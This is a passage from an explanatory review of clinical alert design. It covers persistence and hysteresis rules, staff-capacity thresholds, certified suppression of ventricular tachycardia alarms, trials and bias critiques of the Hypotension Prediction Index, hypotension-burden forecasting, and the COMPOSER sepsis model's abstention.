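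A persistence rule requires the probability to stay above the threshold for several forecasts before the system raises an alert. The rule removes fewer false alarms when errors persist from one forecast to the next, as they tend to. Suppose that on the ward with 19 false positives a day, each false positive has a 60% chance of being followed immediately by another. The 19 then fall into about eight runs, and about five of these last for at least two forecasts. Requiring two in a row would therefore cut the false runs that reach staff only from eight to five, and it would delay every correct alert by 15 minutes. If false alarms were independent and affected 1% of forecasts, the same rule would nearly eliminate them.

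In *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures*, Yoon, Jeanselme and colleagues (2020) used several minutes of data, rather than a single reading, both to define hypotension and to decide when to alert. A hypotension event required at least five of ten consecutive one-minute readings to show both a systolic pressure of 90 mmHg or less and a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg or less. To decide on alerts, they trained a second model on the first model's risk scores over the last 5, 10 and 30 minutes, including their average, extremes and spread.

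The table shows how each step changed the alerts in MIMIC-III patients, using a risk-score threshold of 0.5:

| Alert system | Alerts per patient per hour | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 7.39 | 57.7% |
| With the second model | 4.93 | 65.2% |
| With a 15-minute silencing period as well | 0.79 | Not reduced, according to Yoon and colleagues |

The silencing period removed 84% of the remaining alerts, far more than the second model did. The final system caught 92.4% of the patients who became hypotensive, but it still sent 0.79 alerts per patient per hour. For 20 patients, that is about 16 alerts an hour, or one every four minutes. Hyland and colleagues' system would send one an hour for the same 20 patients, though for a different event.

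Hypotensive patients also accounted for an unusually large share of the stays in the validation data, at 41%. If the share on a real unit were 15% and the model worked equally well, the positive predictive value would fall from 65% to about 32%.

Frequent alerts also precede some events by chance. Hyland and colleagues counted an event as predicted if any alarm came between eight hours and five minutes before it. At their alarm rate, random alarms would precede about a third of events by eight hours or less, so predicting 90% is far better than chance. At the rate of 0.79 an hour, random alerts would precede about four-fifths of events by two hours or less, so a sensitivity of 92.4% is much less impressive, especially if alerts more than two hours early also count.

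Hysteresis uses two thresholds, one to raise an alert and a lower one to re-arm it. Suppose successive exceedance probabilities are 28%, 31%, 29%, 32%, 29%, 33%, 18% and 31%. A single threshold of 30% gives four alerts, one for each upward crossing. If the system re-arms only when the probability drops below 20%, it gives two, at the two values of 31%. Hyland and colleagues' reset after recovery works similarly, because the next alarm depends on a change in the patient instead of on elapsed time. Hysteresis would also suit a patient like the one in San Francisco whose heart rate stayed just above the limit of 130 for days.

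### Alert budgets and staff capacity

An alert budget starts from the number of alerts staff can answer. If a nurse can visit ten extra patients a day and the ward makes 1,920 forecasts, the hospital can look for the threshold that would have produced ten alerts a day in past data, after silencing. Duke plans to do something similar at one of its hospitals, setting the thresholds from past performance and the workload nurses can manage. At its main hospital, the system sends the charge nurse 8.7 notifications a day.

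A budget fixes the number of alerts regardless of whether they are worth answering. With a budget of ten alerts a day, the tenth alert on a quiet day might be for a patient whose exceedance probability is only 2%. On a bad day, 15 patients might be above a cost-based threshold of 10%, and five of them would not trigger an alert. The hospital could use the cost-based threshold as a minimum and treat days when more than ten patients are above it as evidence that it needs more staff.

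Limited capacity also reduces the value of a good model. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate a realized net benefit, which counts only the patients whom staff can treat. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free, so correct recommendations beyond the third bring no benefit. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of the lost benefit. *Decision Curve Analysis for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Next-Day Transfer* (2026) also combines a decision curve with staff workload, to choose a threshold for finding intensive-care patients who could join a clinical trial.

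Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, show that the best threshold can change with the number of staff. In their worked example, 100 people compete for 20 places in a service. A person has a 10% chance of requesting a place, which rises to 60% if the algorithm flags them. The algorithm ranks people perfectly by need, and need is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If there are more than 20 requests, the service picks among them at random. The last column below adds up the need of the people served:

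| People flagged | Requests | People served | Total need served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30 | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40 | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10 people leaves five places empty. Flagging 20 fills every place, but eight places go to unflagged people, who have less need on average. Flagging 30 is slightly better because more of the requests then come from people with high need. Beyond 30, the extra people flagged have lower need and begin to take places from those with higher need.

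Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy uses the larger of two numbers of flags. The first just fills the available places, and the second gives the highest average need among the people served.

They then applied this to sepsis alerts at NewYork-Presbyterian, using records from 85,160 encounters at eight hospitals. The hospital system was considering using a risk score to alert a physician assistant to check on patients. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. The outcome is how many patients with sepsis the assistant checks during the shift.

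Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients reached up to 40% fewer of these patients than the best threshold did. This is because each fixed threshold suits an assistant with time for a particular number of checks. The probability that a patient is checked is again assumed to be 10% without a flag and 60% with one, so flagging 40 of the 200 patients leads to an average of 40 checks, and flagging 80 leads to 60. When the assistant had time for only 20 checks, the best policy for the score from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, was to flag the top 8%, or 16 patients.

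The best model also depended on how many patients the assistant could check. The Epic score ranked patients better overall, at 0.826 out of 1, compared with 0.806 for a model that Chan and colleagues trained. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, using the second model's ranking reached 13% more sepsis cases on average, because it was more accurate at the top, where the checked patients came from.

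These results come from a simulation, so no nurse or physician assistant received the alerts. A clinician at the hospital estimated the probabilities of 10% and 60%. Chan and colleagues assume that the assistant picks patients at random when there are too many to check. When they let the assistant favour the highest scores, their threshold stayed close to the best one except at very low capacity, and the fixed thresholds lost up to 50%.

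A more serious limitation for alert design is that the only harm the simulation counts from false alerts is the time they take up. When there are enough staff to check everyone, the best policy in this model is to flag every patient. On a real ward, that would teach staff to ignore the flags, and the chance of a check would fall below 60%. The study is good evidence that a hospital should revisit its threshold when staffing changes, but the threshold it recommends is probably too low where staff have time to spare.

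### Suppressing alarms with a guarantee

Some monitor alarms are too dangerous to silence based on the average harm from errors. Ventricular tachycardia can be fatal, but most alarms for it are false. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested whether software could suppress false alarms with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes.

Syed and Yasaei used VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and 71% were false. A neural network estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine from the heart's electrical signal and, where available, a pulse or blood pressure signal. The software retains the alarm if the probability is high, suppresses it if low, and otherwise defers it for review. Syed and Yasaei don't specify a bedside procedure for deferred alarms, and the safe choice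 would be to let them sound until someone has reviewed them.

The guarantee covers only the suppressed alarms. With a budget of 5%, the method must establish with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of them are genuine. It applies a suppression rule to past alarms that the network didn't train on, calculates an upper limit on the rule's true error rate, and accepts the rule if that limit is 5% or lower.

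The calculation is simple when none of the suppressed alarms in the past data was genuine. If the rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 cases without an error are enough to certify one rule.

Developers usually try many rules and keep the best. If they test hundreds of unsafe rules, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, some will probably pass. Syed and Yasaei correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance by the number of rules. They tried 59 limits on the probability, each combined with 15 limits on a second score for the quality of the signal, which makes 885 rules. Each rule must then meet a limit of 0.05/885, or about 0.006%. The table shows how many suppressed alarms the past data must contain:

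| Rules tried | Cases needed if none was genuine | Cases needed if one was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 |
| 59 | 138 | 185 |
| 885 | 191 | 242 |

The number of cases grows slowly, but the correction made a large difference when data were scarce. In the stricter of their two procedures, Syed and Yasaei chose a rule on one set of alarms and certified it on another, repeating this 15 times with different splits and training runs. They could certify a rule in only one of the 15 runs when choosing from all 885 rules, but in seven when choosing from 30 rules that used only the probability.

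They then used the first set of alarms to decide how many rules to consider, and tested only the chosen rule on the second set. This method certified eight of the 15 runs. They devised it after seeing the poor result with 885 rules, so it needs testing on other data. The signal-quality score didn't improve suppression in any comparison on the original signals, so most of the 885 rules added tests without a benefit.

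Skipping the correction would have been unsafe. When Syed and Yasaei simply chose the rule that suppressed the most alarms while staying within 5% on past data, that rule exceeded 5% on new data in 10 of 15 runs. When they applied the upper limit but didn't correct for the number of rules, 3 of 14 certified rules exceeded 5%. With the full correction for 59 rules, none of 14 certified rules did.

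The best results came from the collection's standard test set of 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine. Choosing from 59 rules with a 5% budget, Syed and Yasaei certified a rule in each of three training runs. On average, these rules suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. The worst run suppressed 256 false alarms and three genuine ones. Rules chosen from the larger set of 885 suppressed 70.4% of the false alarms. These figures come from the less strict procedure, which chose and certified each rule on the same past alarms. When Syed and Yasaei used separate sets of alarms for the two steps, only two of the three runs passed.

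A 5% budget means that at most 5% of the alarms the software silences may be genuine. The share of all genuine alarms that it silences can be higher. In the larger experiment, the software silenced 10,138 alarms with a 10% budget. Of these, 690 (6.8%) were genuine, which is within the budget, but they made up 16% of all genuine alarms. With a 5% budget, the software silenced 105 genuine alarms, or 2.4% of all genuine alarms. Syed and Yasaei therefore recommend judging the method by its results at 5%.

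The guarantee is also an average over all suppressed alarms, so it has the same weakness as the average coverage of prediction intervals. Among suppressed alarms with no usable pulse or pressure signal, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with complete signals. A hospital could choose never to suppress alarms without a usable pulse or pressure signal, which made up only 6% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but the collection has about two alarms per recording and doesn't identify patients. No one has yet tried the method at the bedside.

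Applying the same 5% budget to forecast alerts would fail for a different reason. If crossings follow only 20 of 1,000 forecasts, a system that suppresses every alert has an error rate of 2% among its suppressed alerts, which is within the budget even though the system misses all 20 crossings. The budget works for ventricular tachycardia because 29% of those alarms are genuine.

For forecasts, a hospital would instead need to limit the share of crossings that come without an alert, and the same arithmetic applies. To certify that one alert rule misses at most 5% of crossings, the hospital would need 59 independent past crossings, all preceded by an alert, or 93 with a single miss. A rule with a true sensitivity of 80%, like the one at the start of this section, would almost never pass.

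## Forecasting low blood pressure during surgery

Surgery is the closest clinical test of acting on a forecast vital sign. An anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout the operation and can give fluid or drugs soon after a warning, so staff capacity limits the response much less than on a ward. A commercial system that warns of low blood pressure has been available since about 2018, and more than 1,500 patients have taken part in randomised trials of it.

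### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, warns that mean arterial pressure may soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. It uses the arterial waveform, the curve of blood pressure over each heartbeat. The waveform usually comes from a catheter in an artery, but it can also come from a cuff.

*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) describes how the developers built the index. They calculated 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of hypotension 5, 10 or 15 minutes later by adding up the weighted features and converting the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor shows the result as a number from 0 to 100, without an interval. The company has not published the full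 list of features or their weights.

The monitor sounds an alert when the hypotension prediction index reaches 85, the usual alert level (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025, *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*). If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a message on the screen suggests treatment.

The choice of treatment depends on the hospital's protocol. In the largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), anaesthetists were to act when the index rose above 80. They first checked other measurements on the same monitor to find the likely cause, such as too little fluid, relaxed blood vessels or a weak heartbeat. They then gave 250 ml of fluid, a 5 to 10 mg dose of the vasopressor ephedrine, or a continuous infusion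 of norepinephrine. Because the trials test the forecast together with extra measurements and treatment rules, they can't isolate the forecast's effect.

### Less hypotension, but no clear benefit to patients

HYPE, a trial published in 2020, randomised 68 patients at a hospital in Amsterdam, and 60 completed it. One group had the index and a treatment protocol, and the other had standard care. The target mean arterial pressure was at least 65 mmHg in both groups. The trial's published plan, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, called for staff to connect the control patients to the same monitor but cover it completely.

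The main outcome was a time-weighted average, which multiplies the depth of hypotension below 65 mmHg by its duration and divides by the length of the operation. For example, ten minutes at 55 mmHg during a 250-minute operation gives 10 × 10 / 250 = 0.4 mmHg. The median time-weighted average was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. The median time below 65 mmHg was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes without it.

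That is a large difference, but the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index, so they may have watched those patients more closely or treated them more readily.

A second trial, with 214 patients, gave a different result. *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* describes the plan to record the index for every patient but show it to the anaesthetist in only one group. Showing anaesthetists the index did not reduce hypotension. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* lists the trial investigators' possible explanations: the warning was too short, the treatment steps were too complicated, or anaesthetists ignored the alert.

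*Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* reports that a later analysis of that trial did find less hypotension in the episodes where clinicians acted on the alert. This is weak evidence because nobody randomised which alerts the anaesthetists acted on. They may have acted mostly when the pressure was easy to raise.

Like HYPE, most of the other small trials found less hypotension when the index was used. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021), a trial of 99 patients, the median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. But patients in the index group had more hypertension and received more of the vasopressor phenylephrine, which suggests that some of the treatment was excessive. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery, in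 which an index of 70 was enough to prompt treatment. The index group had less hypotension, but 5 of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group.

Those trials were too small to show whether patients were better off. HYT, the trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, was designed to do so. It analysed 917 patients who had major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. The control group's anaesthetists could use any monitoring except the index. The table gives the share of patients with each outcome:

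| Outcome | With the index | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any kidney injury within 7 days | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received vasopressors or similar drugs during surgery | 89.1% | 76.9% |

Only the difference in drug use was statistically significant. It suggests that the index changed what the anaesthetists did. But the trial didn't record blood pressure or how closely staff followed the protocol, so it can't show whether the extra drugs reduced hypotension.

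HYT's results also don't rule out a moderate benefit. The investigators designed the study to detect a fall in moderate or severe kidney injury from 10% to 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 46% lower risk to a 49% higher one.

Combining the trials doesn't resolve this. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the seven that measured blood pressure, patients managed with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. In the four that reported patient outcomes, the odds of kidney injury were 15% lower with the index and the odds of complications were 10% higher, but both differences could be due to chance. HYT supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients in those four trials, so the pooled outcomes mostly reflect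 that one trial.

*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (2025) pooled 11 trials and also found less hypotension but no significant difference in kidney injury. The true reduction in hypotension may be smaller than reported. The first of these two reviews rated the blood pressure results at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index. An earlier review, *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* (2024), found signs of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may be unpublished.

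Even a real reduction in hypotension might not help patients. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care*, an editorial by Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), points out that nobody knows whether hypotension during surgery causes the complications that tend to follow it. Both could result from poor health or a difficult operation. In trials, aiming for specific blood pressure levels hasn't consistently improved outcomes.

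### How data selection inflated the index's accuracy

*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* gives the developers' results as 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity five minutes before hypotension, and 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity fifteen minutes before. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that these figures are too high because of how the developers chose the data.

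For cases with hypotension, the developers took the waveform 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the pressure fell below 65 mmHg. For cases without hypotension, they took it from the middle of a 30-minute period in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. The current pressure was therefore always above 75 mmHg in cases without hypotension, but could have any value in cases with it.

Suppose patients have a pressure of 70 mmHg at 1,000 moments, and hypotension follows 300 of them. An alert at 70 mmHg would be correct 30% of the time. The developers' rule excludes the other 700 moments, because a pressure of 70 can't be part of a normal period. Hypotension follows all 300 that remain, so the alert appears to be correct every time.

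Enevoldsen and Vistisen noticed the problem from the shape of a published accuracy curve. At one threshold, the index seemed to detect more than 60% of hypotensive events without any false alerts. They found such certainty hard to imagine, and Wijeysundera and colleagues also consider it unlikely because hypotension during surgery can have many causes, including blood loss. Enevoldsen and Vistisen then simulated blood pressures and applied the developers' selection rule. This raised the current pressure's score for ranking cases from 0.75 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

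Wijeysundera and colleagues note that the simulation doesn't prove the index itself is inaccurate, because outsiders can't examine the algorithm. But they also cite a study of real patients that predicted hypotension by extending the recent trend in pressure in a straight line. A similar selection rule raised that method's score from 0.69 to 0.88.

The selection rule may also have made the index itself worse, because the developers applied the rule to the training data as well as the test data. In the training data, hypotension always followed a pressure below 75 mmHg, so no other feature of the waveform could improve predictions below that level. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspect that the index is little more than the current pressure on a different scale.

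They found eight later validation studies. Three used the same selection rule, and another three had similar accuracy curves but didn't explain how they chose their cases without hypotension. One avoided the bias and found a score of only 0.77 for the index, but it had just 77 hypotensive events. Only one study compared the index with the current pressure. The index scored much higher, 0.93 against 0.81, but the index's accuracy curve had the same suspicious shape.

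### The developers' replies

The original paper defended leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg by arguing that an alert followed by a pressure in this range isn't an important error and might even be useful. An anaesthetist may well want to know that the pressure is heading for 67. But the alert may also lead the anaesthetist to give a drug that the patient doesn't need, and a test that leaves out such cases can't measure how often this happens.

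Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), including Feras Hatib, who led the original study, responded with *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. They analysed data from earlier studies both in the original way and forwards, starting from the index and checking what happened next. A forward analysis is closer to an anaesthetist's experience because it includes moments when the outcome is still unclear. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite this work when they warn that alerts from the index and from simple pressure limits both have low positive predictive values.

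A later study by Davies and others used a broader definition, counting an alert as correct if haemodynamic instability followed within 15 minutes. Instability meant low mean arterial pressure, low blood flow, relaxed blood vessels or a large variation in the amount of blood pumped per beat. In 1,683 surgical patients, 94.6% of alerts at an index of 85 were correct, which supports the idea that many alerts not followed by hypotension still signal a problem. But lowering the alert level to 50 only reduced the figure to 91.4%, so instability must be very common in these patients, and alerts at random moments might also be correct most of the time.

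### Comparison with the current blood pressure

If the index mostly reflects the current pressure, a simple alarm set slightly above 65 mmHg should work as well. *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension during Noncardiac Surgery* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 100 patients. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the index scored 0.89, the current pressure 0.88 and a straight-line extension of the recent trend 0.85. The positive predictive value was 32% for the index and 33% for an alarm at 72 mmHg.

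Rellum and colleagues, whose team included several investigators from HYPE, analysed 448 hypotensive events in 91 patients. The anaesthetists had not seen the index. An alert counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began:

| Alert | Positive predictive value | Events missed | Average warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 | 31% | 1.1% | 2.4 |
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 56% | 1.1% | 2.6 |
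| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 20% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 27% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50% | 0.5% | Same as the index |

The 40-second delay, a persistence rule that filters out brief dips, matters much more than the choice between the index and the current pressure. Straight-line extrapolation did badly here. When it used the change over one minute, it missed more than half of the events, because small rises in pressure just before hypotension often made the line slope upwards.

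The table also shows that the index isn't a calibrated probability. Hypotension followed only 31% of the alerts at an index of 85, which an anaesthetist could reasonably read as an 85% chance. As with Yoon and colleagues' tachycardia score, the share of cases with an event differed between the developers' data and practice.

Rellum and colleagues still see a case for the index. Monitors don't currently offer a pressure alarm with a 40-second delay, and no trial has tested one. They argue that such an alarm would need the same testing as the index before anyone assumed it worked as well in practice. That is fair, but the index also needs to be tested against such an alarm. HYPE compared the index with standard care, so a well-set pressure alarm with the same treatment protocol might have reduced hypotension as much. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues recommend trials that compare the two at matched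 alert levels.

Wijeysundera and colleagues describe a trial of 1,598 patients in which extra alerts when systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg did not reduce hypotension, possibly because the alerts came only after it had started.

### Forecasting the pressure and its uncertainty

The index doesn't forecast blood pressure in mmHg, so an anaesthetist can't tell from it whether the pressure is heading for 64 or 45. Kapral, Dibiasi and colleagues (2024) instead forecast blood pressure itself, continuously during surgery, and tested their models on outside data in *Development and external validation of temporal fusion transformer models*. A model of this type can also give a prediction interval, as TFT-multi does, but the interval's coverage would need checking in surgical patients.

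*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) forecasts percentiles of the hypotension burden over the next 15 minutes. The burden adds up how far mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg in each minute. Four minutes at 60 mmHg give a burden of 4 × 5 = 20 mmHg·min, and ten minutes at 45 mmHg give 200. A forecast of burden can therefore distinguish a brief dip from a long, deep fall, which a yes-or-no forecast can't do.

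Zhao, who works at GE Healthcare, used VitalDB, a public collection of recordings from 6,388 operations at Seoul National University Hospital. The study included 3,423 of these operations, on 3,304 adults who had a general anaesthetic and a catheter in an artery, and made 100,247 forecasts at five-minute intervals. Each patient's data went into only one of the training, validation and test sets. Zhao fixed the models and alert thresholds before looking at the test results, so those results could not influence the choice.

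The models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Their inputs were the patient's age and sex, the latest pressure, and the average, extremes, spread and trend of the pressure over the past 5, 15 and 30 minutes. One version forecast the burden directly. The other, the residual model, forecast how far the burden would differ from a persistence forecast. Zhao also tested both versions with six extra inputs, mostly about recent low pressures.

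The table shows the results for the 90th percentile, the level that the burden should exceed only 10% of the time. The loss is the pinball loss, so lower is better, and coverage is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast percentile:

| Model | Loss (mmHg·min) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, corrected using past errors | 2.900 | 90.7% |
| Boosting with the latest pressure only | 2.538 | 90.9% |
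| Residual model | 2.256 | 91.2% |
| Direct model | 2.196 | 91.2% |
| Direct model with extra inputs | 2.193 | 91.3% |

Zhao chose in advance to compare the residual model with persistence. The residual model's loss was 22% lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from 0.487 to 0.814, excludes zero. A model given only the latest pressure achieved more than half of this improvement. The extra inputs made almost no difference in the test data.

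Coverage was close to 90% for every model, including persistence, so only the loss distinguished the better forecasts from the worse ones.

### How the alerts performed

Zhao turned the forecasts into alerts by setting a threshold on the 90th percentile of burden. An episode of hypotension was at least two consecutive minutes below 65 mmHg. It counted as an opportunity for a warning only if the previous five minutes had been normal and the model could have made a forecast 1 to 15 minutes before it. The test set had 589 such episodes in 242 patients.

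Each new alert could earn credit for only one episode. Without this rule, an alert that never switched off would appear to catch everything. On the validation data, Zhao chose the threshold that caught the most episodes with no more than 0.25 unmatched alerts per hour, meaning alerts that came neither before nor during an episode. The table shows the test results for persistence and for the direct model with extra inputs:

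| Forecast and alert rule | Episodes caught | Positive predictive value | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, one forecast above the threshold | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.46 |
| Direct model, one forecast above the threshold | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.51 |
| Direct model, hysteresis | 13.1% | 11.0% | 0.46 |
| Direct model, two forecasts in a row | 16.3% | 14.0% | 0.45 |

The last rule caught 96 of the 589 episodes, about one in six, with a median warning of six minutes. It did better than a single forecast on both measures, probably because requiring two in a row removed some false alerts and so allowed a lower threshold. Zhao concludes that these results don't support a claim of reliable early warning.

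The index's miss rate of about 1% in Rellum and colleagues' study can't be fairly compared with the miss rate of Zhao's models. A pressure that falls gradually to 65 mmHg has to pass through 72 first, so an alarm near that level will catch almost every event, even if only just before it happens. Zhao's models made a forecast only every five minutes, and warnings of less than a minute didn't count.

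### Why a calibrated forecast gave poor alerts

The use of the 90th percentile largely explains the positive predictive value of 14%. Suppose the system alerts when the 90th percentile of the forecast burden is above 20 mmHg·min. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, an alert means that the patient has at least a 10% chance of a burden above 20. When the 90th percentile is just above 20, the chance that the burden will be lower than 20 is still nearly 90%. A positive predictive value of 14% is therefore compatible with good calibration.

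The percentile also doesn't show how likely hypotension is. One patient might have an 11% chance of hypotension that would almost certainly be severe. Another might have a 60% chance of hypotension that would usually be mild, with only a 10% chance of a burden above 20. Both have a 90th percentile of about 20, so this rule would trigger an alert for both or for neither. A model that estimated the probability of a new episode would suit Zhao's alert test better, but it wouldn't predict severity.

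Forecast burden tends to be highest when the patient is already hypotensive, because low pressure often continues. A forecast made then can be accurate and lower the loss, but it comes too late to be a warning. Zhao's figures imply that the rule with two forecasts in a row raised about 690 alerts. Roughly 350 were unmatched, and another 240 came during an episode or duplicated an earlier alert. Excluding those 240, the positive predictive value would be about 22%.

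Persistence shows this problem most clearly. It gives the same forecast for every patient with a pressure of 65 mmHg or more, so it doesn't distinguish between a patient at 66 and one at 95. Almost all of its alerts came during hypotension.

The direct model improved on persistence before new episodes. In cases with five normal minutes beforehand, its loss was 2.252, compared with 3.018 for persistence. But part of that improvement probably came from patients who did not develop hypotension. For such a patient, lowering the forecast 90th percentile from 20 to 0 mmHg·min reduces the loss by 0.1 × 20 = 2 mmHg·min. This improves the forecast but gives the anaesthetist no additional correct alert. About 68% of all the test forecasts were followed by no hypotension.

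The cases without hypotension also make the coverage figure less reassuring. Their burden is zero, which can't exceed the forecast because the forecast is never below zero. All of the misses, about 9% of cases, therefore came from the third or so of cases with some hypotension. In that group, the burden was above the 90th percentile roughly a quarter of the time. This would happen even with a perfect model, but it means we can't infer much from 91% coverage about the patients who most need a warning.

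The models also had no data on drugs, bleeding or the surgeon's actions, any of which can change blood pressure within minutes. A sudden fall between two five-minute forecasts could not trigger an alert in time, and the rule that required two forecasts in a row needed even earlier signs. Some alerts may also have been correct but scored as false because the anaesthetist treated the patient.

A hospital could accept many false alerts if each correct one brought a large benefit. By the cost rule, a positive predictive value of 14% is good enough only if missing an episode is at least six times as bad as a false alert. Zhao doesn't estimate how bad either error is. HYT, the largest trial of acting on such warnings, found no clear benefit to patients, so there is little evidence that a missed episode is that much worse than a false alert.

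## Early-warning systems in hospital use

Most early-warning systems used in hospitals give staff a risk score. Evaluations of these systems can show whether alerts help patients, which the trials of blood-pressure prediction in surgery did not settle. These evaluations are only indirect evidence about prediction intervals, because none of the systems below forecasts a vital sign or shows a range around it. The most relevant system is COMPOSER, a sepsis model that gives no score when a patient's data are too unfamiliar.

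### How COMPOSER decides whether to give a score

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built at the University of California San Diego to warn of sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour, the model processes 40 items from the patient's record, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, in three stages.

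The first stage reduces the influence of old measurements. The software expresses each measurement as a distance from the average, then multiplies it by

2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−a²d/24)))

Here d is the number of hours since staff took the measurement, and a is a setting that the network learns for each item. A new measurement keeps its full weight. At the start of training a is 1, so a measurement from 24 hours ago keeps 54% of its weight and moves about halfway towards the average. A small network then condenses the results into a list of 40 numbers.

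The second stage, the conformal step, compares the patient's list with two reference sets, one of septic examples and one of non-septic. For each set, the software measures how unlike the examples the new patient is, then calculates a p-value, which is the share of examples that are at least as unusual. If each set has 1,000 examples, and 30 of the septic and 80 of the non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08. COMPOSER requires a p-value above 0.05 for at least one set, so this patient goes on to the third stage, which estimates the risk of sepsis. If both values were 0.05 or lower, COMPOSER would label the hour "indeterminate" and give no score.

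Shashikumar and colleagues use conformal prediction only to decide whether the model should make a prediction at all, not to set the width of an interval. They picked the reference examples from the training data, searching for the limits on missing values and prediction error that gave the best results. New patients are therefore not exchangeable with the examples, even at the same hospital, so the 0.05 level doesn't limit abstention to 5% of ordinary patients.

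In practice, COMPOSER declined to score 14% to 25% of all hours, depending on the group of patients. It abstained about half as often when patients had sepsis:

| Setting | Non-septic hours declined | Septic hours declined |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Across the study's six groups, the system abstained on every septic hour for a median of only 1.1% of septic patients. This is reassuring, because a system that abstains on unfamiliar patients could abstain most often on the sickest. Patients with sepsis probably have more tests, which would leave fewer gaps in their records.

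Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these cases by how much data is missing, so that a patient with large gaps might get more laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month as a sign that the model may need retraining.

### False alarms at a second hospital

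Shashikumar and colleagues then applied COMPOSER to 45,812 intensive-care patients at Emory University Hospital, which had supplied no training data. COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

The positive predictive value rose surprisingly little, from 23.0% to 24.3%. If COMPOSER had removed 85% of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones, the value would have risen to about 67%. The value would have stayed near 24% only if COMPOSER had also lost about 84% of the correct alarms.

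The figures more likely come from different ways of counting. With 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and a positive predictive value of 23.0%, the plain network would have raised 0.088 correct alarms per patient-hour. But only 3% of the hours were septic, so it could not have raised more than 0.03. The mismatch may arise partly because Shashikumar and colleagues silenced the model for six hours after each alarm in some of their calculations, which limits it to about 0.17 alarms per patient-hour. The plain network's 0.296 must therefore be a count without silencing, though its positive predictive value may have been calculated with silencing.

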